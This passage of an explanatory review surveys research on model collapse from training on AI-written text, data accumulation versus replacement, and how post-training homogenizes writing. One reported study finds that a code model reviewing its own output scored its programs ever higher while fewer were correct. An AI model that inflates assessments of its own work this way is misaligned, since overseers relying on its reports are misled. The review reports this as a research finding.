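| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |
| Gender gap in recognising professions | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Score on SOFA, a test of social bias | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before performance clearly declines. The first seeded round supports this, since the gender gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly moved. The pattern is less clear in later rounds. In the few-shot version, the gender gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level, by which time the model's MMLU score was no better than random guessing among four options.

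Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on the text the model was training on in each round, so the fall they saw isn't good evidence that the model was improving. From the first round on, a model had written most of that text, and it became easier to predict. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real articles and saw it rise. A developer who tested a model only on recent web text could also mistake falling perplexity for improvement if enough of that text came from similar models.

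Counting a rare category can mislead too. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The random noise that the researchers added to some of the generated data had pushed other items into the bag category and moved typical bags away from its centre.

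Zhang and colleagues also asked whether one can predict such losses without running the whole chain. They trained many models for a single generation, each on a different mixture of common and rare examples, and used the outputs to calculate the risk that the core of the rare category would fall below half its original share after six rounds. For nine of ten simple generators, the average error in the predicted risk was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing from round to round, it was 16.4 points. Each training set had only 128 examples and included some fresh real data, so the method has not been tested in a pure replace regime or on anything as large as a text corpus.

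### Reviewing the output before training on it

Programmers usually check code before they add it to a shared project, which might stop errors from reaching the next model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested this mainly with SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some rules were independent of the model, such as checking whether a program compiles, while others relied on the model's judgment of its own code. Another version had no review.

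Every version scored lower on programming tests at the end than at the start. The independent checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The model's own judgments seemed useful at first but then stopped filtering out bad programs. In the clearest case, the model gave its programs higher and higher scores while fewer of them were correct.

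Review changes the mix of programs as a quality filter changes the AI share of a corpus, except that it acts again in every round. Suppose that two kinds of program start at 50% each, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the good kind and 60% of the bad kind. If the model copies the accepted programs exactly, the good kind rises to 60% after one round and 88% after five. If the reviewer comes to accept both kinds 95% of the time, the shares stop changing, as if there were no review. Review by the model itself tends towards this because the reviewer changes along with the programs and so loses its independence, as a human reference does when AI text alters it.

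The calculation also applies to good reviewers. Applying any fixed rule often enough concentrates the output on whatever is most likely to pass, so a check that improves correctness can still reduce variety.

### How the experiments differ from real training

These experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways. The language models were small, and each generation trained on only a few thousand texts or a few million tokens, which makes sampling error far larger than in a web-scale corpus.

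Other features make the experiments too mild. Most of the language experiments fine-tuned models that had already learned from human text, and Liu and Han restarted from the original model in every generation, so human text kept influencing the results through the model's parameters. Shumailov and colleagues, Liu and Han, and the seeded version of Proskurina and colleagues also began every generated passage with words from a human text. A model trained from scratch on only model output would lack both of these human influences.

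The source of the generated text also differs. In most of these experiments, a model continued or imitated a dataset. AI text on the web comes largely from post-trained assistants, and people choose the prompts, supply facts, edit the results and decide what to publish. Post-training and these choices add human information, but they also heavily favour some outputs over others. Experiments with a single model and a fixed set of prompts capture little of either effect.

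On the real web, many models also train on one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects of this. Liu and Han ran a small experiment in which three models wrote into a shared pool and all trained on it. All three stayed diverse with separate seeds, but with repeated random numbers, the two models prone to collapse shifted the shared pool away from its starting point.

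A model can also take in its own output without retraining, if it finds that output through a search engine. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this by turning a model's answers into articles and giving them back to it as sources. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This feedback affects what a finished assistant writes, and so what later reaches the web, but not the base model.

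The biggest difference is that developers keep the older human text, and people go on writing more.

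## Does collapse still happen when human text is kept or keeps arriving?

If developers keep their existing human text, the average error of successive models stays within a fixed limit, even if all later text comes from models. If people also keep writing, the error can fall towards zero. Both results come from simple mathematical models, which assume that AI text is a faithful sample of the model that wrote it. Because the results are about average error, they don't show what happens to rare content.

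### Keeping the old text

In the accumulate regime, each generation of models learns from all the earlier data as well as the newest. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the replace regime in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns the weights from real examples whose outputs contain random noise. Its predictions for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, form the second dataset. Each later model adds another dataset of the same size.

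The first model has an error, e₁. A model that learned only from the second dataset would have the error e₁ + e₂, where e₂ comes from the fresh noise. The second model learns from both datasets equally, so its error is the average of e₁ and e₁ + e₂, which is e₁ + e₂/2. The same reasoning gives e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 for the third model. Each round of noise has less effect than the last because it is averaged over more datasets.

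The errors e₁, e₂ and so on are independent and equally large on average. The expected squared error of the nth model is therefore the first model's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the replace regime, nothing dilutes the noise, so the errors add up and the multiplier is n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a purely synthetic dataset that grows by the same amount each round. The multiplier is then roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. So a growing dataset doesn't keep the multiplier bounded unless it also includes the original data.

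| Generation | Replace | Growing but purely synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, and the error is still within the bound. But the other 99% has not reduced the error. If people had supplied all 100 datasets, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's.

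### Tests on language, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple stories. Every generation started from an untrained network, unlike in most of the language experiments in the previous section. Each generation predicted the original kind of story less well when new stories replaced old ones, but as well or better when the stories accumulated. A purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, as the theory predicts.

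However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories at a kindergarten reading level. The experiment shows that small models can preserve a distribution of simple AI-written stories, which has a much smaller tail than human writing.

A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules behaved similarly over eight generations, and its error stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. A model that generates images of faces ended up producing essentially one face when the images were replaced. Accumulating the images slowed the decline, but the error still rose and the faces became less varied. They still differed in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

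### Keeping everything but training on part of it

Developers can't always train on all the data they have kept. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using data across three types of task. One way was to let real and synthetic data accumulate but train each generation of models on a sample of fixed size. They found that performance then worsened gradually.

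In *Position*, a survey of research on collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that the error in this regime appears to stabilise, but that nobody had proved it does. The two descriptions are compatible if the error rises slowly and then levels off. A rough calculation for the simplest task, estimating an average, gives that pattern, with the error levelling off at about three times the first model's. Each model adds its own sampling error, but this makes up a shrinking part of the growing pool.

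### When people keep writing

In all of these regimes, the human text arrives once, at the start. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study what happens when new human data keeps arriving but nobody can tell it apart from AI data. Earlier studies of fresh human data either discarded the older data or assumed that developers could separate human data from AI data.

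Turgeman and Tirer study the repeated fitting of a Gaussian distribution. The process works as follows:

1. The first model estimates the mean and spread of a set of real samples.
2. A new batch arrives. Each sample in it comes from the current model with probability α, and from the real distribution otherwise.
3. The batch joins the pool without labels.
4. The next model estimates the mean and spread of the whole pool, and the process returns to step 2.

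Suppose that the current estimate of the mean is off by δ. On average, the AI samples in the next batch are also off by δ, and the real samples are not off at all, so the whole batch is off by αδ. If the batch contains n_b samples and brings the pool to N, the error inherited by the next model is

δ × (1 − (1 − α) × n_b / N)

The real samples in each batch therefore remove a fraction of the error, equal to their share of the enlarged pool. That fraction shrinks as the pool grows. Repeated reductions of this kind bring the error to zero only if the fractions add up to infinity, which gives Turgeman and Tirer's condition. The estimates converge on the true distribution if and only if

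Σ (1 − α_t) × n_b(t) / N_(t+1) = ∞

where t counts the rounds. The same condition decides whether the mean, the spread and the distribution as a whole converge.

With batches of equal size, n_b / N falls roughly as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and so is any fixed fraction of it, so the model converges for any constant AI share below 100%. It also converges if the human share falls to zero slowly enough. A human share of 1/ln(t + 2), which is still 14% after 1,000 rounds and 7% after a million, falls slowly enough. A share of 1/√t, which is 3% after 1,000 rounds, falls too fast, and the error never reaches zero. If no human data arrives after the first round, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value, which agrees with the accumulate result.

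### How fast the error falls

Convergence may take far too long to be useful. If AI writes a constant share α of each batch and all batches are the same size, the squared sampling error falls as 1/N, as it would with purely human data, while the squared inherited error falls as 1/N^(2(1 − α)). The slower of the two determines the overall rate, and they fall equally fast at α = 50%. Below that share, the total error is larger than with purely human data but falls at the same rate. Above it, the inherited error falls more slowly than the sampling error, so convergence slows as the AI share rises.

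| AI share of each new batch | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times as much |
| 99% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10¹⁵ times as much |

Turgeman and Tirer simulated the process until the pool held a million samples. With an AI share of 90%, the pool contained roughly 100,000 real samples but estimated the mean only about as well as 100 real samples alone, so perfect detection would have made the data about 1,000 times more useful. For AI shares above about 65%, the error also rose before it began to fall. At a share of 90%, it rose by 25%.

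The AI share of new text matters most here, because the old human pages that a fresh crawl copies again add no new information to the pool. The most relevant of the earlier figures are Pew's 35% for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, which is below the threshold, and Graphite's 50% for new articles, which is about level with it. This comparison is loose because web text comes from many models and is nothing like a Gaussian.

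Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs, again mixing real and generated images without labels. With any constant AI share below 100%, image quality stayed better than at the start, but it improved more slowly at higher shares. At high shares the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest their simple model and training method may be responsible.

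### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They claim that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that mixing in real data does not generally prevent it.

They also study linear regression, but their synthetic data comes from a source whose answers follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. The size of the mismatch is c². If a dataset contains n examples with d inputs each, noise of variance σ² and a synthetic share α, the error on real data is approximately

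σ²d/n + α²c²

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows and the second does not. The table below gives the error for σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1.

| Synthetic share | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 24% | 0.0676 | 0.0577 |

"Collapse" here means that the error stops falling at some level above zero, however low. When 24% of the data is synthetic, using a hundred times as much data reduces the error by only about 15%. When 1% is synthetic and the dataset is large, the error is twice what it would be with real data alone, but still tiny.

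Dohmatob and colleagues saw such plateaus in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In their language experiment, they trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of stories from another GPT-2 model and "original" stories, which again came from a language model (Mixtral). Moderate amounts of GPT-2 text slowed the models' improvement, and the researchers expect that improvement to stop eventually.

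They also found that performance can degrade more in larger models. In theory, this happens when the mismatch is large, although the effect can reverse in models that are very large relative to their data. When they trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on generated stories alone, the larger models did better at first, but the smaller ones overtook them beyond about 30 billion training tokens.

### Do the two results conflict?

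The two results are mathematically consistent because they assume different sources of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the source fixed, so its errors stay the same however much human data arrives. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, the source is the latest model, which makes smaller errors each time because it has learned from the latest human data.

Dohmatob and colleagues also study a setup in which they train each model on a mix of new real data and the previous model's output. The original mismatch then fades as α^(2t), where α is the synthetic share of the data and t is the number of rounds. With a synthetic share of 50%, about 0.1% of the mismatch is left after five rounds. When almost all the data is synthetic, however, the error grows with every round, much as it does in the replace regime.

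Dohmatob and colleagues are still sceptical of this way of mixing real and synthetic data. Models trained on the mixture did worse than models trained on only its real part, and they argue that maintaining the mixture would require developers to tell real from synthetic data over many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer's process doesn't need data to be labelled as real or synthetic, which weakens the second objection, at least for Gaussians.

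The rest of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions:

- a catastrophic rise in average error
- any rise in average error compared with training on real data
- average error that grows without limit
- variety that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how fast error falls as the dataset grows
- the loss or merging of major groups in the data
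- the loss of the tail
- the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain

For linear regression, they classify the accumulate regime as collapse under only the second and fifth definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the third, while Dohmatob and colleagues mainly have the fifth in mind, so the same curve can support both conclusions. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

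Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error under realistic conditions. But they expect models to lose some of the tail, and they could not predict how much or how quickly. They also point out that researchers had not connected definitions of collapse other than rising average error to the different ways of keeping data. Three of the survey's four authors had also worked on the accumulate papers, so the survey is not an outside assessment of those papers.

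### What happens to rare phrases

A safety limit that depends on how rarely people do something needs accurate estimates of rare behaviour, and a bound on average error does not guarantee them. The simple phrase model from the previous section gives some idea of how keeping the old text affects rare content. In that model, only 16% of the phrases that occur once survive ten generations under the replace regime.

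In the accumulate regime, those phrases all survive because the original corpus stays in the pool, but their frequencies still drift. If a phrase happens to be missing from the second corpus, its share of the pool halves, which makes it more likely to be missing from the third. By the time the pool contains ten corpora, about 6% of these phrases still occur only once, at a tenth of their original frequency, while others have become several times too common. The typical error is about three quarters of the original frequency, though their average frequency remains correct.

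In this model, a limit based on the combined frequency of many rare behaviours would therefore remain fairly reliable, but a limit on one particular behaviour might not. The drift is also much smaller for phrases that were initially more common, with a typical error of about 7% for a phrase that occurred 100 times.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that at the scale of today's text data, people could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse, where only a single output is left. In the replace regime, rare phrases vanish long before then.

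Real networks also don't copy frequencies exactly. Glasses disappeared from the generated faces even though the original photographs remained in the training data, presumably because the model was too simple to learn the less common features well.

### When AI text is not a fair sample of the model

Turgeman and Tirer assume that the AI samples in each batch come straight from the fitted model, but most AI text on the web comes from post-trained assistants.

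An assistant's settings alone can make a large difference to how varied its text is. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had assistants rephrase a sentence 50 times in a row. When an assistant always chose the most probable next word, it usually ended up repeating a few sentences. One model alternated between "begin" and "start" in the same short sentence. When the assistants instead picked words at random, weighted by probability, they produced many more versions.

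A shift like this does not always cause visible damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated some of their stories with a setting that strongly favours probable words. This made the models deteriorate faster when each new set of stories replaced the earlier data, but average performance held up when the stories accumulated.

A consistent shift can nevertheless stop a model from ever reaching the human average. The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Take some measurable feature of text, such as average sentence length, and suppose that published AI sentences are always b words longer than those the latest base model would write. If the base model is m words above the human average, its published text is m + b words above it. A new batch with an AI share of α is then α(m + b) above the human average. The base model stops moving when new batches match it, so that m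 = α(m + b), which gives

m = αb / (1 − α)

The base model settles 0.32b from the human average when the AI share is 24%, b away at 50%, and 9b away at 90%. More data of the same kind does not reduce this distance. All three cases satisfy Turgeman and Tirer's condition for convergence, but the model converges on the wrong value because their assumption about the source of AI text no longer holds.

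The largest of these figures is unrealistic, because if b were five words, people would have to tolerate AI sentences 50 words longer than their own. Post-training probably pulls a model partly towards a fixed style, whatever the base model is like. If assistants always wrote sentences b words longer than people do, the base model's average sentence length would settle only αb words from the human average. Its squared error would be α²b², which has the same form as the plateau that Dohmatob and colleagues found for a fixed source.

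The model also takes time to settle. The table compares a fixed style with a repeated shift and includes the point where the pool has grown to ten times the original human corpus.

| AI share of new text | Fixed style, final distance | Repeated shift, pool ten times as large | Repeated shift, final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.24b | 0.26b | 0.32b |
| 50% | 0.50b | 0.65b | 1.00b |
| 90% | 0.90b | 1.6b | 9.0b |

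At an AI share of 24%, about the current figure for web pages with substantial text, which assumption is right hardly matters. Most of the distance comes from mixing AI text into the corpus, and feedback between generations adds little. Feedback becomes important once AI writes most new text, but even then the model approaches its final position very slowly if developers keep the older data.

### Do newer crawls produce worse models?

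Turgeman and Tirer motivate their work by observing that models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. This is weak evidence that AI text does no harm, because developers changed much else at the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third generation on 15 trillion, while computing power also grew and filtering improved.

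The FineWeb experiment by Thomas and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Models trained on only the last five years of data usually did better on the next year's web pages than models trained on the full data. For cut-off dates after 2022, the five-year sets would have had a higher share of AI text than the full sets, so any harm from AI text was apparently smaller than the benefit of being up to date. But both sets included the newest crawls, so the experiment did not compare training with and without recent AI text.

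Predicting next year's web is also the wrong test for a human reference, because AI will have written part of it and the test rewards a model for imitating that part. For example, people use the evasive phrase from the first section in 1% of answers, and an assistant uses it in 30%. If the assistant writes 24% of the test text, the phrase appears in about 8% of it. A model that predicts 8% then gets the best possible score, and a model that correctly predicts the human rate of 1% scores about 0.1 nats per answer worse.

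A better test would be to train models on equal amounts of text from crawls of different dates, with the same filters, and measure how well they predict new writing known to be by humans. Models trained on older crawls would be at some disadvantage because topics and vocabulary change. Researchers could estimate that disadvantage from crawls made before 2022, which contain almost no AI text.

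## Does AI text make writing more uniform?

AI text is usually less varied than comparable human text, and people who write with an assistant's help tend to write more like one another. Researchers call this homogenization. Unlike model collapse, which requires repeated training, it can happen with a single generation of assistants. The evidence comes from three comparisons that are easy to confuse: between outputs of one model, between outputs of different models, and between texts that people write with AI help. On the open web, where all these kinds of text mix, the measured effect has been modest so far.

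### How much one model repeats itself

Post-trained models are poor at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose among options with equal probability gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks the favoured option was more than a million times as probable as its rival (a gap of over 14 nats). Raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even, hardly helps, because at a temperature of 2 the favoured option would still be about 1,000 times as probable.

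The paper compared base and instruction-tuned models and traced the failure to post-training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites further work in which the same models correctly described the distribution they failed to sample from. Post-training therefore seems to change what a model tends to write more than it changes the model's knowledge.

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, studied ordinary prose instead. They gave instruction-tuned models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, and the titles of questions from a forum for simple explanations, and had the models write the rest. They compared the output with the human originals on five measures of readability and grammatical complexity. The main Llama models' texts varied less than the human ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source. In 12 combinations, the human texts had a long tail of unusually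 complex writing, and the models shortened that tail in nine of them.

The averages also moved, but not always in the same direction. The models made Wikipedia text harder to read and forum answers easier. These results compare one model with many human writers. That is the relevant comparison for a corpus, but it doesn't show whether post-training caused the differences.

### Why post-training narrows output

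Training for reward concentrates probability on whatever scores best. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if one text has the highest reward, a model that only maximises reward should always produce that text. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, under two common training algorithms with no KL penalty, a simple model eventually settles on one good answer even when there are several. An answer that is slightly more probable gets sampled and rewarded more often, which makes it more probable still.

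A KL penalty counteracts this because, under the objective from the first section, equally rewarded answers keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. But human raters may give equally good answers different rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that three answers are equally good and that the reference gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If raters add a bonus of γ × ln(reference probability) to each score, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

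(reference probability)^(1 + γ/β)

With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3 and the shares become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The rarest answer almost vanishes, although it is as good as the others. A larger β would preserve more variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that this reduces accuracy in training.

Averaging people's ratings can also hide disagreement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Automatic raters like those developers use in post-training matched the average human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when responses were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues argue that such raters can score one response above others that people like just as much, and that training then amplifies the difference. Part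 of the drop in agreement is expected because correlations tend to weaken when items differ little in quality.

Studies disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line, averaged over 15 tasks. The paper suggests that Think lost more because its example answers came from only two other models. A third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity.

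Training a model on another model's answers may therefore narrow its output more than training it with rewards does. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

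*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes that post-training is the cause. Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 stylistic features, such as headings and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference. But average overuse of these features rose after tuning in three of the four pairs, by 138% to 1,194%, and four pairs are too few to rule out a large effect. The base models also overused many of the features, so post-training is probably not the whole explanation. Mahapatra attributes much of the overuse to prompts that ask for explanations, which lead a model to draw on formal text in its training data.

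### Do different models give the same answers?

Text from many models could still be varied if each model's writing were uniform in a different way. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having 25 models answer each of 100 real user requests 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

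Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a suitable comparison. The original paper compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.11 figure as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs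 exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. So the models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggests.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In a set of responses from the original project, 90% compared time to a river, about 3% to a weaver, and the rest to a wide range of other things. In new responses from 15 other models, 81% used a river. "Two groups" is therefore a poor description of the answers, though most of them still make the same comparison.

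Neither team measured how often people would choose a river. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

### When models learn from each other

Jiang and colleagues could not establish why different models give similar answers, but they suggest that shared training data or contamination with AI text may be the reason. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reports a small experiment on the effect of exchanging AI text between models.

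Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and gave both the same collection of books. In each later generation, the two models added new text to a shared pool and trained on a mixture of that text and their original human data. The table shows how similar the outputs of two Llama models were before and after 15 generations.

| Material | At the start | After training on human text only | After training on half AI text |
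|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Shared books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Exchanging text made the models more alike on every kind of material, and they also learned from it. In a pair of smaller models, the science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8, while its error on science stayed the same.

Two models that have both learned to solve a problem will give similar answers, so the rise in similarity is not purely a loss. On the shared books, most of the rise happened even without AI text, because both models kept training on them. Developers who draw on the same web archive may get similar models for this reason alone. New human text would presumably slow the convergence, but the experiment added none.

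### Writing with AI help

AI help can make people's writing more alike even when they decide what to write and edit the result. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Those by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those by writers who worked alone. But the stories in both AI groups were roughly a tenth more similar to one another than the stories by people who worked alone.

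*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) tests whether the kind of model affects how similar people's essays become. People wrote about 100 argumentative essays in each of three conditions: alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a post-trained model. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. Most of the effect came from the text the model contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as essays written alone. This is some of the most direct evidence that the loss of variety from post-training carries over into what people write with these models.

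AI suggestions change some people's writing more than others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. A model's typical phrasing changes a text most when the writer's habits are furthest from it, so the average effect can be small even when the loss among less common ways of writing is large.

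Newer studies reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also find that groups produce more similar ideas when they use AI, although the gap between people and models depends on the task. All of this evidence concerns writing done with AI help, so it doesn't show whether people's unassisted writing also changes.

### Has the web become more uniform?

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects outside the laboratory. The study used 33 monthly samples of newly archived pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each page. Pangram v3, a commercial detector, classified the longest paragraph of each English page as human, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, if that paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of newly published websites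 as AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

Dolezal and colleagues then surveyed 853 American adults on six common beliefs about AI text. They tested each belief by checking whether a matching measure rose or fell with the AI share from month to month.

| Belief | Adults who agreed | Measure | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 61% | Similarity of meaning | 0.47 |
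| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72% | Share of positive pages | 0.56 |
| False claims are more common | 75% | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
| Texts are longer but contain less | 61% | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83% | Shared three-character strings | 0.24 |

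Only the correlations for similarity of meaning and for positive tone were statistically significant. Across all months, the average similarity between pages was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages, a 33% difference. AI pages also scored 107% higher on average for positive sentiment.

The correlations are weak evidence that AI text caused the changes. The AI share rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose gradually, including the older trends in web text that Thomas and colleagues found.

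Comparing AI and human pages directly avoids some of this problem, but AI text is especially common on small business sites, which tend to cover similar subjects. Some of the 33% may therefore reflect the pages' subjects rather than whether AI wrote them.

The difference between the two groups also overstates how much more uniform the web as a whole has become. If 35% of pages are AI text, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI pages. If an AI page and a human page are as similar as two human pages, the average similarity across all pages would rise by about 4%. If the similarity of mixed pairs is instead halfway between that of AI pairs and human pairs, the average would rise by about 12%.

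AI text could still have an effect despite the four negative results. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must reach about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The measure of style is also crude, because it records which strings of three letters, spaces or punctuation marks appear near the start of a page, and most English texts share many of these whatever their style.

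The test for false claims is weaker still. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* puts the total at roughly 250 websites, or fewer than eight a month. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI might still be increasing the number of unverifiable claims, which the study did not measure.

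### How users' choices change the result

People see many more AI outputs than they publish. Their choices of which to publish can make published text more or less varied than what the models produce.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, and each writer asks it for three independent metaphors and publishes one. Writers who prefer familiar text and choose a river whenever one is offered will publish it 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Writers who avoid clichés and choose something else whenever they can will publish a river 51% of the time (0.8³). Published text can therefore be more or less varied than the model's answers, depending on how writers choose.

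Rewording the request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on 12 topics and tried five alternative prompts. In one, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and in another, to avoid whatever most language models would write. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Many more answers also became impossible to classify, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

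Such methods work less well when everyone uses the same one. If thousands of people ask for something unexpected, a model may give many of them the same unexpected answer. Each user sees only a few outputs, so they can't tell which ideas other people have already received.

Site owners also select what to publish, keeping text that attracts readers or ranks well in search results. This will make the web even more uniform if familiar text does best, but will favour people who look for unusual outputs or write their own if original text does. None of the experiments above measured this selection, so their results may not predict how varied published text will be.

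### Why better texts can make a less varied collection

The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study improved individually but became more alike. This is possible because variety depends on how the stories in a collection differ, not on how good each one is. Suppose 100 people each have a different story idea that readers would rate 6 out of 10, and an assistant offers them all the same idea, which readers would rate 7. If everyone uses it, each story improves, but the collection goes from 100 ideas to one.

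Each writer has little reason to refuse AI help, because refusing would make their own story worse and barely change the variety of the collection. Readers who see only one story will not notice the loss of variety.

Developers can miss the problem in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that when a model loses variety during reinforcement learning, its reward can keep rising and its individual outputs can still score well. Only a measure that compares many outputs will reveal the loss.

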